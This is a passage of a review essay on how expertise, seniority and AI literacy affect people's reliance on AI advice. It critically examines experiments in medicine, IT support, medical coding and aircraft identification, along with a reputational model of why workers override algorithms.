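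Xu and colleagues tried to address the difference in tasks by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed people as "deferential" if they answered correctly only on photographs where the AI was right. The share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13).

This measure partly reflects knowledge, though. Each person saw only two or three photographs with wrong AI advice. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of them wrong in roughly 70 to 80% of cases, and would then usually count as deferential. So if the students knew less dermatology than the physicians, more of them would look deferential even if both groups treated the AI in the same way. Zewe also reports, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* for MIT News, that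 the most deferential people were the worst at the task without AI, but the definition of deference makes that result likely for the same reason.

Zewe also reports that clinicians did best when they saw the answer without an explanation. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points when they saw a written explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Written explanations did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy.

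### Does it help to answer before seeing the AI's answer?

If experts resist wrong advice by comparing it with their own view, they should resist it better when they form that view before seeing the advice. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. The other half saw the suggestion immediately, answered, and then reconsidered with it hidden.

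The paper's abstract reports that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong, but the detailed results are weaker. The order had no significant effect on final accuracy across all photographs, either for lay people (p = 0.65) or for physicians (p = 0.57). The evidence of harm comes mainly from the share of deferential people. Among lay people, this share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw the AI first, but the increase was not significant for any single type of explanation. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations.

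The flaw in the deference measure matters less here, because random assignment should make the two halves about equally knowledgeable. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is only three or four physicians. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first is sensible and may well help, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does. Seeing the AI's advice first also doesn't always impair judgment. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the AI's marks before the scan itself, and the very experienced readers were still no more suspicious than when they worked alone.

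### Doctors with training in AI

The tasks so far used images, and many of the participants had no preparation for working with AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references.

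Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Blinded reviewers scored each physician's reasoning, including the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points.

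Medical qualifications and some training in AI did not fully protect physicians from the AI's errors. The trial compared physicians by the advice they received, not by their experience, so its main result doesn't show whether long practice helps.

It is also debatable whether the trial shows automation bias. Wrong information makes people less accurate whatever its source, and a doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result or a colleague's mistaken note will often reach a wrong diagnosis too. Even someone who gives an adviser exactly the right weight will lose accuracy when the adviser is wrong. The trial did not give some physicians the same errors from a human source, so it cannot show that they were too ready to believe a machine. It also did not record what physicians thought before they saw the recommendations, so it cannot show that they gave up correct views of their own. The 14 points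 therefore measure the harm that wrong advice did, not whether the physicians relied too much on its source.

A later trial from the same group tested a remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also received a two-part "nudge". They saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, and they saw an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the judgments of three other language models. Physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

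This result may mean that doctors often have the knowledge to catch an error and need only a prompt to look for it, in which case their expertise would help. But the traffic light also gave them a second opinion from three other models, so a physician could improve by trusting the light instead of the recommendation, without thinking further about the patient. Testing a light that came on at random would separate the two explanations.

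The remedy may also work less well outside a trial. Qazi and colleagues planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to share them. Several models are more likely to make the same real mistake, perhaps because they learned from similar text, and the light would stay green when they did.

### When wrong advice looks well supported

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before showing them an AI system's advice. They recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. All but three had completed their residency, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after it. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's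 answer, then answered again. The AI's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

Overall, the AI raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, though, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these cases (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where no cited passage seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

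These physicians checked the advice, often successfully. They adopted correct advice much more often when the citations seemed to support it (77% against 34%). Their checking failed when a cited passage covered the right disease or drug and seemed to support a wrong answer. This suggests that expertise protects people only as far as the material they see lets them spot the error. Every physician had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so answering first doesn't guarantee resistance to wrong advice.

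The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. On harder questions, physicians may have felt less sure of their first answer and also found the AI's evidence more convincing. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have read the passages more generously.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, randomly assigned explanations to 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 patients, the students spread 100 percentage points over five possible treatments, saw GPT-4o's recommendation, and then revised their figures. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time. A student's accuracy was the probability they gave to the right treatment.

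Explanations raised the probability that students gave the right treatment from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. Even students whose first choice was right did badly after receiving wrong advice. They gave the right treatment only 35.7% of the time when the advice came without an explanation, and 21.3% of the time when it came with one.

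Khanna and colleagues grouped the students by how often their first choices were right and how confident they were. They reached the surprising conclusion that competent but uncertain students suffered most from wrong explanations. The table shows the probability students gave to the right treatment when the AI was wrong.

| Students | No explanation | With explanation | Loss in points | Share lost |
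|---|---|---|---|---|
| More competent, more confident | 18.4% | 12.5% | 5.9 | 32% |
| More competent, less confident | 22.4% | 10.0% | 12.4 | 55% |
| Less competent, more confident | 8.6% | 4.9% | 3.7 | 43% |
| Less competent, less confident | 10.6% | 7.6% | 3.0 | 28% |

The more competent students lost more points, but they would have been more accurate without explanations, and they still ended up more accurate than the less competent students. As a share of accuracy without explanations, the losses show no clear pattern by competence. The effect of wrong explanations also didn't differ significantly between more and less competent students. So the experiment gives no good reason to think that competence makes people more vulnerable to persuasive explanations, but it doesn't show that competence protects them either. All the participants were students, including those the paper calls "humble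 experts".

Dratsch had suggested that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. Khanna and colleagues tested this by giving some students a single recommendation and others two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities were more accurate, both without explanations (18.2% against 10.4%) and with them (11.6% against 7.3%). When the AI was right, they were a little less accurate. These figures suggest that showing probabilities mildly protects against wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the harm from wrong explanations worse, because explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without, but the difference between those two drops could be due to chance.

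### Chest X-rays and years of experience

The largest study seems to contradict the idea that experience matters at all. In it, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI and estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, on a scale from 0 to 100. AI reduced some radiologists' average error by as much as 1.4 points and increased others' by as much as 1.3.

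Neither years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, nor previous use of AI tools predicted which radiologists gained. A statistical model used all three characteristics to divide the radiologists into groups with higher and lower predicted gains, but the two groups' actual gains were almost the same, at 0.07 and 0.09 points. The margins of error were about 0.3 points either way, so a moderate difference is still possible.

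Skill at the task didn't reliably predict the gain from AI either, as long as researchers measured skill and gain on separate X-rays. A radiologist who has bad luck on a few X-rays when reading alone will probably do better on a second reading with AI, even if the AI is useless. Measuring skill and gain on the same X-rays will therefore make poor readers appear to benefit most. In the chest data, poor unaided performance was strongly linked to benefit from AI when both were measured on the same X-rays, but the link was no longer statistically significant with separate sets.

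Wrong advice made the radiologists less accurate. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced their error by an average of 0.7 points, but when it was off by more than 80 points, it increased their error by 16.8. The AI was that far off in only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in which it was within 20 points.

### Why the results can differ

That imbalance explains much of the apparent contradiction. The finding about years of experience concerns the AI's average effect across all its advice, nearly all of which was good. The mammography and aneurysm studies looked at what happened when the advice was wrong. Experience could make a big difference when the advice is wrong and still barely affect the average, because wrong advice was rare.

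The table gives an invented example with an AI that is right 95% of the time.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without AI | 70% | 80% |
| Right answers when the AI is right | 80% | 88% |
| Right answers when the AI is wrong | 20% | 68% |
| Average gain from using the AI | 7 points | 7 points |
| Right answers when the AI is wrong and gives a persuasive explanation | 10% | 34% |

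The novice loses 50 points when the advice is wrong, and the expert loses only 12. Their average gain is the same because the novice gains slightly more from the AI's right answers, which are 19 times as common. With these same two people, expertise would appear to make no difference in a study of average gains but a large difference in a study of wrong advice. In the last row, the explanation halves both people's remaining right answers. The expert loses 34 points as a result and the novice loses 10, so experts could appear more vulnerable in a study of explanations.

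The third row matters most to anyone who relies on a person to catch an AI system's errors, and the evidence there mostly favours experience. In mammography, brain scans and radiography, more experienced people were less affected by wrong AI advice. Experience usually gave only partial protection, and qualified doctors in mammography and dermatology still made many errors that followed wrong advice.

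Differences in measurement don't explain everything. AI helped inexperienced readers of brain scans find many more real aneurysms, while very experienced readers had almost no room to improve. The chest X-ray data showed no such difference in average benefit. Experience may matter most in the first year or two. The inexperienced aneurysm readers had at most a year of neuroradiology experience, whereas the chest analysis split its radiologists at six years and would have missed an early effect. But the mammography results don't fit that explanation well, because the improvement there was larger between moderately and very experienced radiologists than between inexperienced and moderately experienced ones.

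The amount of protection also varied between studies. Very experienced radiologists resisted the false aneurysms almost entirely, but those in the mammogram study gave the wrong category to more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The false aneurysms were normal features that a specialist may recognise on sight, such as a loop in a blood vessel, whereas choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be a matter of judgment. If that is the reason, experience protects people when it helps them see errors, and much less when the right answer is debatable. The aneurysm study may instead have happened to include three unusually careful neuroradiologists, which can't be ruled out with such a small group.

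## How do task experience and seniority change reliance on AI at work?

The medical studies mostly measured experience in years, but experience at work can also mean practice at a particular task, or rank and tenure in an organisation. A head of radiology may have 25 years in the field but read fewer scans each week than a junior colleague. These kinds of experience could affect reliance differently, since practice may help people judge whether a suggestion is right, while rank may make them worry more about the consequences of a wrong one.

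### An experiment with IT support workers

Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied IT support staff at a large Indian technology company who resolve "help tickets", or requests to fix problems such as a forgotten password or a broken server. The company has more than 7,000 "runbooks", each with instructions for one recurring problem, and finding the right one by hand can take half an hour. Its engineers had built a tool that compares the text of a ticket with the runbooks and lists the closest matches. The worker picks one and checks its settings, and the tool carries out the steps.

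The 153 volunteers had up to 15 years of IT experience, with an average of 6.0, but had been at this company for an average of only 2.2 years. After an hour of training, each had four hours to resolve eight tickets. For most volunteers, these were four problems that each appeared twice, once to resolve with the tool and once by hand. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the volunteers this.

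On average, workers resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% by hand, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the gap varied widely with experience. The table shows how much higher or lower the share of resolved tickets was with the tool.

| Years of IT experience | Workers | All tickets | Only the first time a worker saw each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 45 | −21 points | −29 points |
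| 4 to 6 | 44 | +16 | −1 |
| 7 to 9 | 26 | +20 | +21 |
| 10 or more | 38 | −5 | +5 |

Allen and Choudhury also fitted a curve to the difference between the tool and manual work. In one version, the part that depends on experience is 0.085 × years − 0.006 × years², which peaks at about seven years (0.085 / (2 × 0.006)).

They explain the curve by two opposing effects of experience. People get better at judging whether a suggestion is right, but this improvement slows, as it does with most skills. Experience also makes people more reluctant to accept suggestions, including good ones. The tool's benefit therefore rises at first, then falls once reluctance grows faster than ability.

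### Does the experiment show both forces?

The evidence for the curve is fairly good. It appeared in a test that fitted separate lines to low and high experience, and in a machine-learning model that did not assume any particular shape. Staff at different levels received different tickets, but the curve also appeared among mid-level staff alone. However, the benefit for workers with four to six years of experience disappears in the last column of the table, which was meant to rule out the possibility that people did better on problems they had already seen. Only the group with seven to nine years clearly gained in both columns, and it had just 26 people.

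The evidence for the two forces is weaker. One would measure ability by how often people at each level of experience reject wrong suggestions, and aversion by how often they reject right ones. People had about 612 tickets to resolve with the tool, and its top suggestion was wrong on only about 60. That is roughly 15 wrong suggestions for each of the four groups, too few to show whether experience helped people spot them.

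As a group, the workers showed some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They rejected about 37% of the wrong top suggestions and 16% of the right ones. But right suggestions were so much more common that these rejections did more harm than good. Workers chose the right runbook on 80% of tickets, but would have reached 90% by always accepting the top suggestion.

Most rejections of correct advice happened when a worker "released" a ticket, leaving it for someone to resolve by hand later. The most experienced workers rejected correct advice more often than those with moderate experience, but about as often as the least experienced. Allen and Choudhury argue that novices and veterans rejected it for different reasons, since aversion that simply grows with experience can't explain this pattern.

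The main evidence is the kind of ticket each group released. Tickets that novices released took colleagues at the same level about nine minutes longer than the tickets novices attempted. There was no such difference for veterans. Novices therefore seem to have given up on problems they didn't understand, while veterans released tickets for some reason other than difficulty. That reason could be aversion to the algorithm, but this comparison doesn't show it.

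More experienced workers resolved a larger share of the tickets they attempted, although the trend narrowly missed statistical significance in the strictest analysis. This shows that experience helps people finish a ticket, which includes correcting the settings, but it isn't direct evidence that experience helps them notice a bad suggestion. Allen and Choudhury describe these analyses as exploratory.

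In interviews, workers with two or three years of experience said they didn't know enough to judge the AI tool's suggestions. Veterans said that the company's systems depend on each other in ways the tool might miss, and that they would be held responsible for any damage. One said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook."

The veterans' caution may have been reasonable. If a suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, accepting it is worthwhile unless a wrong one would do more than nine times as much harm as a right one would do good. A right one might save half an hour of searching, while a wrong one that takes down a key server could do far more than nine times as much harm. The experiment counted every released ticket as a failure and didn't account for possible damage, so it can't show whether veterans were too cautious. It also provides no evidence about older workers,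 because all participants were between 23 and 35.

### Medical coders: practice against seniority

Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2024), in *Friend or Foe?*, distinguish practice at a task from seniority. They studied medical coders, who read patients' charts and record the conditions as standard codes that affect how much insurers are paid. An AI system highlighted sentences that might justify a code, and the coder made the decision. Coders who had done more of this task gained more from the AI, but senior coders gained less than junior ones. These findings can both hold because time in the job is only a rough guide to how much of a particular task someone has done.

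The seniority figures come from an earlier version of the study, which appears in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Healthcare Quality and Efficiency* (Wang, 2020). This version covers 1.2 million charts that 548 coders reviewed between July 2017 and October 2018. In July 2018, 80 of the coders got the AI. Managers helped to choose them and favoured people who were likely to stay, so this was not a randomised experiment. Wang compared how the time per chart changed for coders with the AI and for those without it.

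By this comparison, the AI saved 1.6 minutes per chart, or about 11%. Coders with less than ten years in the job saved 2.1 minutes. Those with ten years or more took 0.1 minutes longer, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Coders did not get faster at kinds of coding the AI didn't support, which suggests that the overall saving came from the AI.

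Two details make the contrast between junior and senior coders less clear. About 1.6 minutes of the 2.3-minute difference came from the coders without AI, among whom juniors slowed down more than seniors. Among coders with the AI, juniors improved relative to seniors by only about 0.7 minutes. If something other than the lack of AI slowed the juniors in the comparison group, the study overstates how much more the AI helped juniors than seniors. Also, among coders who regularly worked in the morning, afternoon and night, seniors with the AI seemed to save about 1.2 minutes per chart in the morning and afternoon (p < 0.1 for each), but not at night.

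### Was the senior coders' distrust a mistake?

Wang attributes the smaller gain among senior coders to low trust in the AI. In focus groups and a survey, senior coders complained more than junior coders about the AI's errors, and some said they still read the whole chart. To see how much this could matter, Wang gave 100 charts to nine other coders and assigned three to each working method.

| Method | Minutes per chart | Codes found per chart |
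|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15.4 | 1.61 |
| AI, but review the whole chart anyway | 21.8 | 1.64 |
| AI, and check only what it found | 8.5 | 1.51 |

This test shows that someone who reads everything and also checks the highlights can be slower than someone with no AI. If senior coders worked this way, that would explain why they saved no time. The test did not measure trust, because the coders were following instructions.

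They may still have had good reasons. The company had set the AI to catch about 95% of the codes, so a coder who checks only its findings will miss about 5%. In the nine-person test, coders who worked this way found 6% fewer codes than those without AI. That difference could be chance, but it is close to the expected 5%. Wang puts the average value of a code at several thousand dollars, so missing 0.1 codes per chart could cost hundreds of dollars, far more than seven minutes of a coder's time, unless the same condition turned up in another of the patient's charts.

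The senior coders' complaints were also accurate. Only about 30% of what the AI flagged was a valid code.

Senior coders may have used the AI to find more codes rather than to work faster. With the AI, they found about 0.06 more codes per chart than the comparison with other senior coders would predict, while the figure for junior coders was −0.01. The evidence for the senior coders' gain is weak (p < 0.1), and Wang found no significant difference between the two groups. But researchers who measure only speed could mistake careful checking for a failure to benefit from AI.

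The dissertation explains senior coders' low trust mainly by their confidence in their own expertise, whereas Wang and colleagues suggest in the later version that broader job responsibilities probably lowered it. In INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), Agarwal says senior employees avoid AI because they see the risks of relying on it. This resembles what the IT veterans said about having to answer for damage. Neither study varied people's responsibilities, so neither can show that responsibility caused the caution. An employer could test this by making randomly chosen workers at the same level answerable for errors.

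### Overriding advice to look skilled

Workers may also override an algorithm because following it makes them look replaceable. Weitzner (2024) uses a mathematical model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* to show that this can happen even if everyone is rational and knows how accurate they are.

In the model, a worker forecasts one of two outcomes, such as whether an investment will pay off. The worker is equally likely to be highly skilled or less skilled, and only the worker knows which. A highly skilled worker is more accurate than the algorithm, and a less skilled one is less accurate. The worker and the manager see the algorithm's forecast before the worker makes one. Once the outcome is known, the manager revises their opinion of the worker's skill, and the worker's future pay depends on that opinion.

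The firm would get the best forecasts if less skilled workers always followed the algorithm and highly skilled workers always used their own judgment. But if only highly skilled workers overrode the algorithm, a single override would prove that a worker was skilled, even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. Less skilled workers would therefore start overriding it too.

In the outcome Weitzner derives, highly skilled workers always report their own judgment. Less skilled workers sometimes override the algorithm when they disagree with it, just often enough that overriding and following are equally good for their reputation. Suppose less skilled workers are right 60% of the time, the algorithm 80% and highly skilled workers 90%. Under Weitzner's equations, less skilled workers then override the algorithm in about 55% of disagreements. The table shows how likely the manager then thinks the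 worker is to be highly skilled.

| | Forecast turns out right | Forecast turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker agrees with the algorithm | 54% | 13% |
| Worker overrides the algorithm | 73% | 31% |

When a less skilled worker disagrees with the algorithm, the worker is right only 27% of the time, so overriding it usually produces a wrong forecast. But a wrong forecast hurts the worker's reputation less if it went against the algorithm than if it followed it, and a right one helps more. The manager's estimate of the worker averages a little under 43% whether the worker overrides or follows, so the worker has no reason to prefer either.

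The firm loses from these reputational overrides. Its forecasts would be right 85% of the time on average if everyone used the algorithm efficiently, but they are right 79.5% of the time, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. In a more extreme example from Weitzner, less skilled workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and highly skilled workers 62%, yet the less skilled workers follow the algorithm only about 1.5% of the time when they disagree with it.

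### How to tell reputation from overconfidence

Overconfident workers also override good advice, and they would do so even if nobody else could see what the algorithm recommended. In Weitzner's model, by contrast, the inefficient overrides disappear if only the worker sees the recommendation, because the manager can no longer tell who overrode it. They also disappear if pay doesn't depend on reputation.

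An employer could hide the algorithm's advice from managers for a random half of decisions. If workers override the algorithm less often when managers can't see its advice, that would suggest they do so to protect their reputations. No change would suggest overconfidence or another private motive. The employer could also ask workers in confidence whether they or the algorithm are more accurate. Less skilled workers in Weitzner's model would say the algorithm is, while overconfident workers would say they are.

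Weitzner points out that permanently hiding the advice would cause problems, because the people who maintain an algorithm need to see its output and the firm would lose a way to identify skilled workers. Paying everyone a fixed long-term wage would remove the incentive to override the advice, but might attract mainly less skilled workers.

Concern for reputation can't explain all reluctance to take advice, because Logg and colleagues' online participants had no manager to impress and still gave the algorithm too little weight. Weitzner's model also fits the two workplace studies poorly. Weitzner expects reputation to matter most when decisions are important and infrequent, because a manager who sees many decisions soon learns how good a worker is. But each medical coder reviewed roughly 2,000 charts a year, and support staff resolve tickets every day.

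The model also doesn't obviously explain why senior staff would resist AI more. It doesn't include seniority, but if an employer already knows a veteran's record, one more override should reveal little. Newer workers should then be the most tempted to override the AI to impress their employer.

The model's main assumption, that following an algorithm makes a person look less able, has some support. Weitzner cites an earlier study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. Managers may react differently from patients. In the model, a person who wrongly follows the algorithm looks worse than one who wrongly overrides it, but many managers might judge the override more harshly. In such a workplace, concern for reputation would lead people to follow the algorithm too much.

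### Do the patterns hold for generative AI?

It isn't yet clear whether these patterns carry over to generative AI. The coders' AI dated from 2018 and only highlighted sentences, and the IT tool matched the words in a ticket to a list of labels. Veterans complained that a short label gave them too little information to judge whether a runbook was safe. They might accept more good advice from a system that explains its suggestions and answers questions, but in the medical experiments explanations also made people more likely to follow bad advice.

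Allen and Choudhury expect the curve to flatten as tools become more accurate, provided that workers know how accurate the tools are. Weitzner's model predicts fewer overrides as accuracy rises. If the algorithm in the example improved from 80% to 88% accuracy, less skilled workers would override it in about 41% of disagreements instead of 55%. Above 90%, the algorithm would be more accurate than even the highly skilled workers, so they would have no good reason to override it either, and the model would no longer apply.

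To find out whether rank still matters, a workplace study would have to record each AI suggestion, whether it was right, whether the worker accepted it, and the worker's rank and recent practice at the task.

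## Does knowing more about AI change how far people defer to it?

Knowledge of AI is separate from expertise in the task, and the two may affect reliance differently. Task experts can compare the advice with their own answer. A radiologist can do this with a mammogram, for example, without knowing how a neural network works. Knowledge of AI might help people recognize when advice is likely to be wrong, even on tasks they couldn't do themselves.

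Familiarity with AI could also produce an age gap in deference even if age itself had no effect. In Pew's 2026 survey, 66% of people under 30 and 23% of those 65 and over used chatbots. If users of every age gave algorithmic advice a weight of 0.45 and non-users gave it 0.35, the younger group would average about 0.42 and the older group 0.37. That gap would shrink as more older people took up chatbots. It is less than half the gap between users and non-users, so familiarity would need a large effect to create a large age gap. Studies disagree about whether familiarity raises or lowers deference.

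### Familiarity, trust and a stock forecast

Mahmud, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding algorithm appreciation*, asked 327 people online to forecast the S&P 500 share index one month ahead. Participants then saw a forecast labelled as an algorithm's, which was the average of six experts' predictions, and could revise their own. They gave the labelled forecast an average weight of 0.45. Afterwards they rated their familiarity with algorithms and with stock forecasting, and their trust in algorithms.

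People who said they were more familiar with algorithms trusted them more (a standardised coefficient of 0.24), and people who trusted them more gave the advice more weight (0.33). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of about 0.08, so someone one standard deviation more familiar with algorithms would give the advice only about 0.03 more weight through greater trust. Familiarity had no significant effect on weight apart from this effect through trust.

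Even this small effect may not be causal. Participants rated their trust after using the advice, so those who had just followed it may have concluded that they trusted algorithms. Familiarity with stock forecasting didn't predict trust, which supports treating the two kinds of knowledge separately. But participants' ratings of the two correlated at 0.48, perhaps because some people rate themselves highly on everything.

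### A curve across nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected a curved relationship between knowledge of AI and reliance on it. They thought people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would overestimate their understanding and rely on it too much, and people who know a lot would recognise its limits. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident.

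The study included about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

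The table shows how often the researchers' model predicts that people would change their answer after AI advice.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

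When there are only two possible answers, random advice disagrees with a person about half the time. A switching rate of 25% therefore means people switched in up to half of the disagreements.

The evidence for the rise is better than the evidence for the fall. For the combined index, which runs from 0 to 1, the model is

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × background − 1.547 × background²

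plus terms for other characteristics. This peaks at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or 0.42. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31, so for most of them the model links more background to more switching. The 16% in the last row seems to be the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, the same equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The simple averages, without statistical controls, do peak earlier, at around 0.2, and then decline.

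Half of the advice was right, so more switching doesn't necessarily mean more automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence on how well people told good advice from bad, but only for those who did badly in the practice rounds. When these people switched answers after AI advice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than replacing a right answer with a wrong one, rose from about 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI can help people use advice well, although few people had high scores for AI background.

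The survey is also useful for studying age, because participants ranged from 18 to 93 and averaged 46.5. Older people switched slightly less after AI advice, but the estimated difference was under 2.5 percentage points between people 50 years apart in age. That estimate did not control for AI background, so it includes any effect of older people being less familiar with AI in 2022, when the researchers ran the survey.

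### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who receive some training in AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets scored 0.41 on AI background, compared with 0.25 for the survey group.

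When the AI was wrong on the easier rounds, the cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, after statistical adjustment. The raw figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower, apparently because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The cadets also paid more attention to signs of quality. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

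It isn't clear that knowledge of AI made the cadets more resistant to wrong advice than the public. In the regression, being a cadet predicted this resistance, but AI background did not. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52% for the public, who did little better than guessing. Practice scores didn't statistically explain the difference in resistance, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, sex, military training and the year of the survey.

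Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1%), and infer that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice didn't make them readier to accept right advice. The figures probably can't support this inference. The public's 45.1% is 718 of 1,592 rounds, and 1,592 is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The advice should have been right in only roughly 800 of those, so 718 rejections would mean that people rejected right advice about 90% of the time. More likely, the 718 include many rounds in which a person's first answer already matched the advice.

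### Why people who know less may want AI more

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice quizzes and mostly found that those who knew more wanted to use it less. In four surveys, 64% to 74% of respondents expected the opposite.

In one study, 234 students took a 25-question quiz about AI and rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all to submitting its work unchanged. Each additional right answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, or half a point for ten answers. In another study of 401 online participants, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

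Tully and colleagues argue that this happens because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who hears that AI can predict how funny a joke is may imagine that it has a sense of humour, feel awe and want to use it. Someone who knows that AI works by matching patterns is less impressed. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores thought AI was less capable and feared it more, but were still more open to using it. Their sense of magic and awe statistically accounted for the link between lower scores and openness.

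If this explanation is right, the pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. The last study, with 1,006 people, gave some participants tasks associated with distinctly human qualities and others tasks that call for qualities AI shares, such as logic. People with lower scores were more willing than those with higher scores to use AI for the tasks associated with human qualities, but less willing to use it for the others. In an earlier study of 26 tasks, the link between lower scores and willingness to use AI was weaker for tasks that call for qualities AI shares.

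This could reconcile the quiz results with those of Mahmud and colleagues, since forecasting a share index looks like calculation. It also suggests that knowing more about AI could make people rely more on a credit score but less on a chatbot's advice about a friendship. But Tully and colleagues measured willingness and reported use, so their results don't show who accepts wrong advice. They also didn't teach anybody about AI, so other differences between high and low scorers could explain some of the pattern. For example, careless participants who click at random will do badly on a quiz and may also report using tools they have never tried. In the student study, 42% failed an attention check, though the result remained significant after they were excluded.

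### Self-rated and tested knowledge

People who rate themselves as more familiar with AI tend to trust it more, both in the stock experiment and in the 20-country survey of trust in algorithms. Higher quiz scores, however, are more often associated with less willingness to use AI. This difference would make sense if self-ratings partly measure enthusiasm.

Horowitz and Kahn provide the most direct comparison, because the same people reported their exposure to AI and took a quiz. Both measures had a curved relationship with switching, but the people most familiar with AI switched slightly more than the least familiar (22% against 19%), while those with the highest quiz scores switched less than those with the lowest (16% against 22%). The quiz result is fragile because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions correctly.

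Experiments with language models still often ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 participants rated their AI literacy at 5.17 out of 7 on average, and only 38 scored below 5. A sample like this contains few people who think they know little about AI. The ratings can also be unreliable. In this study, 12% agreed that they were never alert to privacy and security problems, probably because some misread the negative wording.

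None of these studies measured overconfidence about AI directly, although Horowitz and Kahn's explanation depends on it. Researchers could measure it by comparing each person's self-rating with their test score. If the explanation is right, people whose self-rating is too high should accept wrong advice most often.

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) proposes that students who know more about AI check its output more but don't necessarily use it less. Awareness alone may not be enough to make people check more, though. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which three interventions sometimes reduced over-reliance on language models but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. The review concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The physicians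 who had 20 hours of AI training but still followed ChatGPT's planted errors fit this pattern.

### How supervision changes with practice

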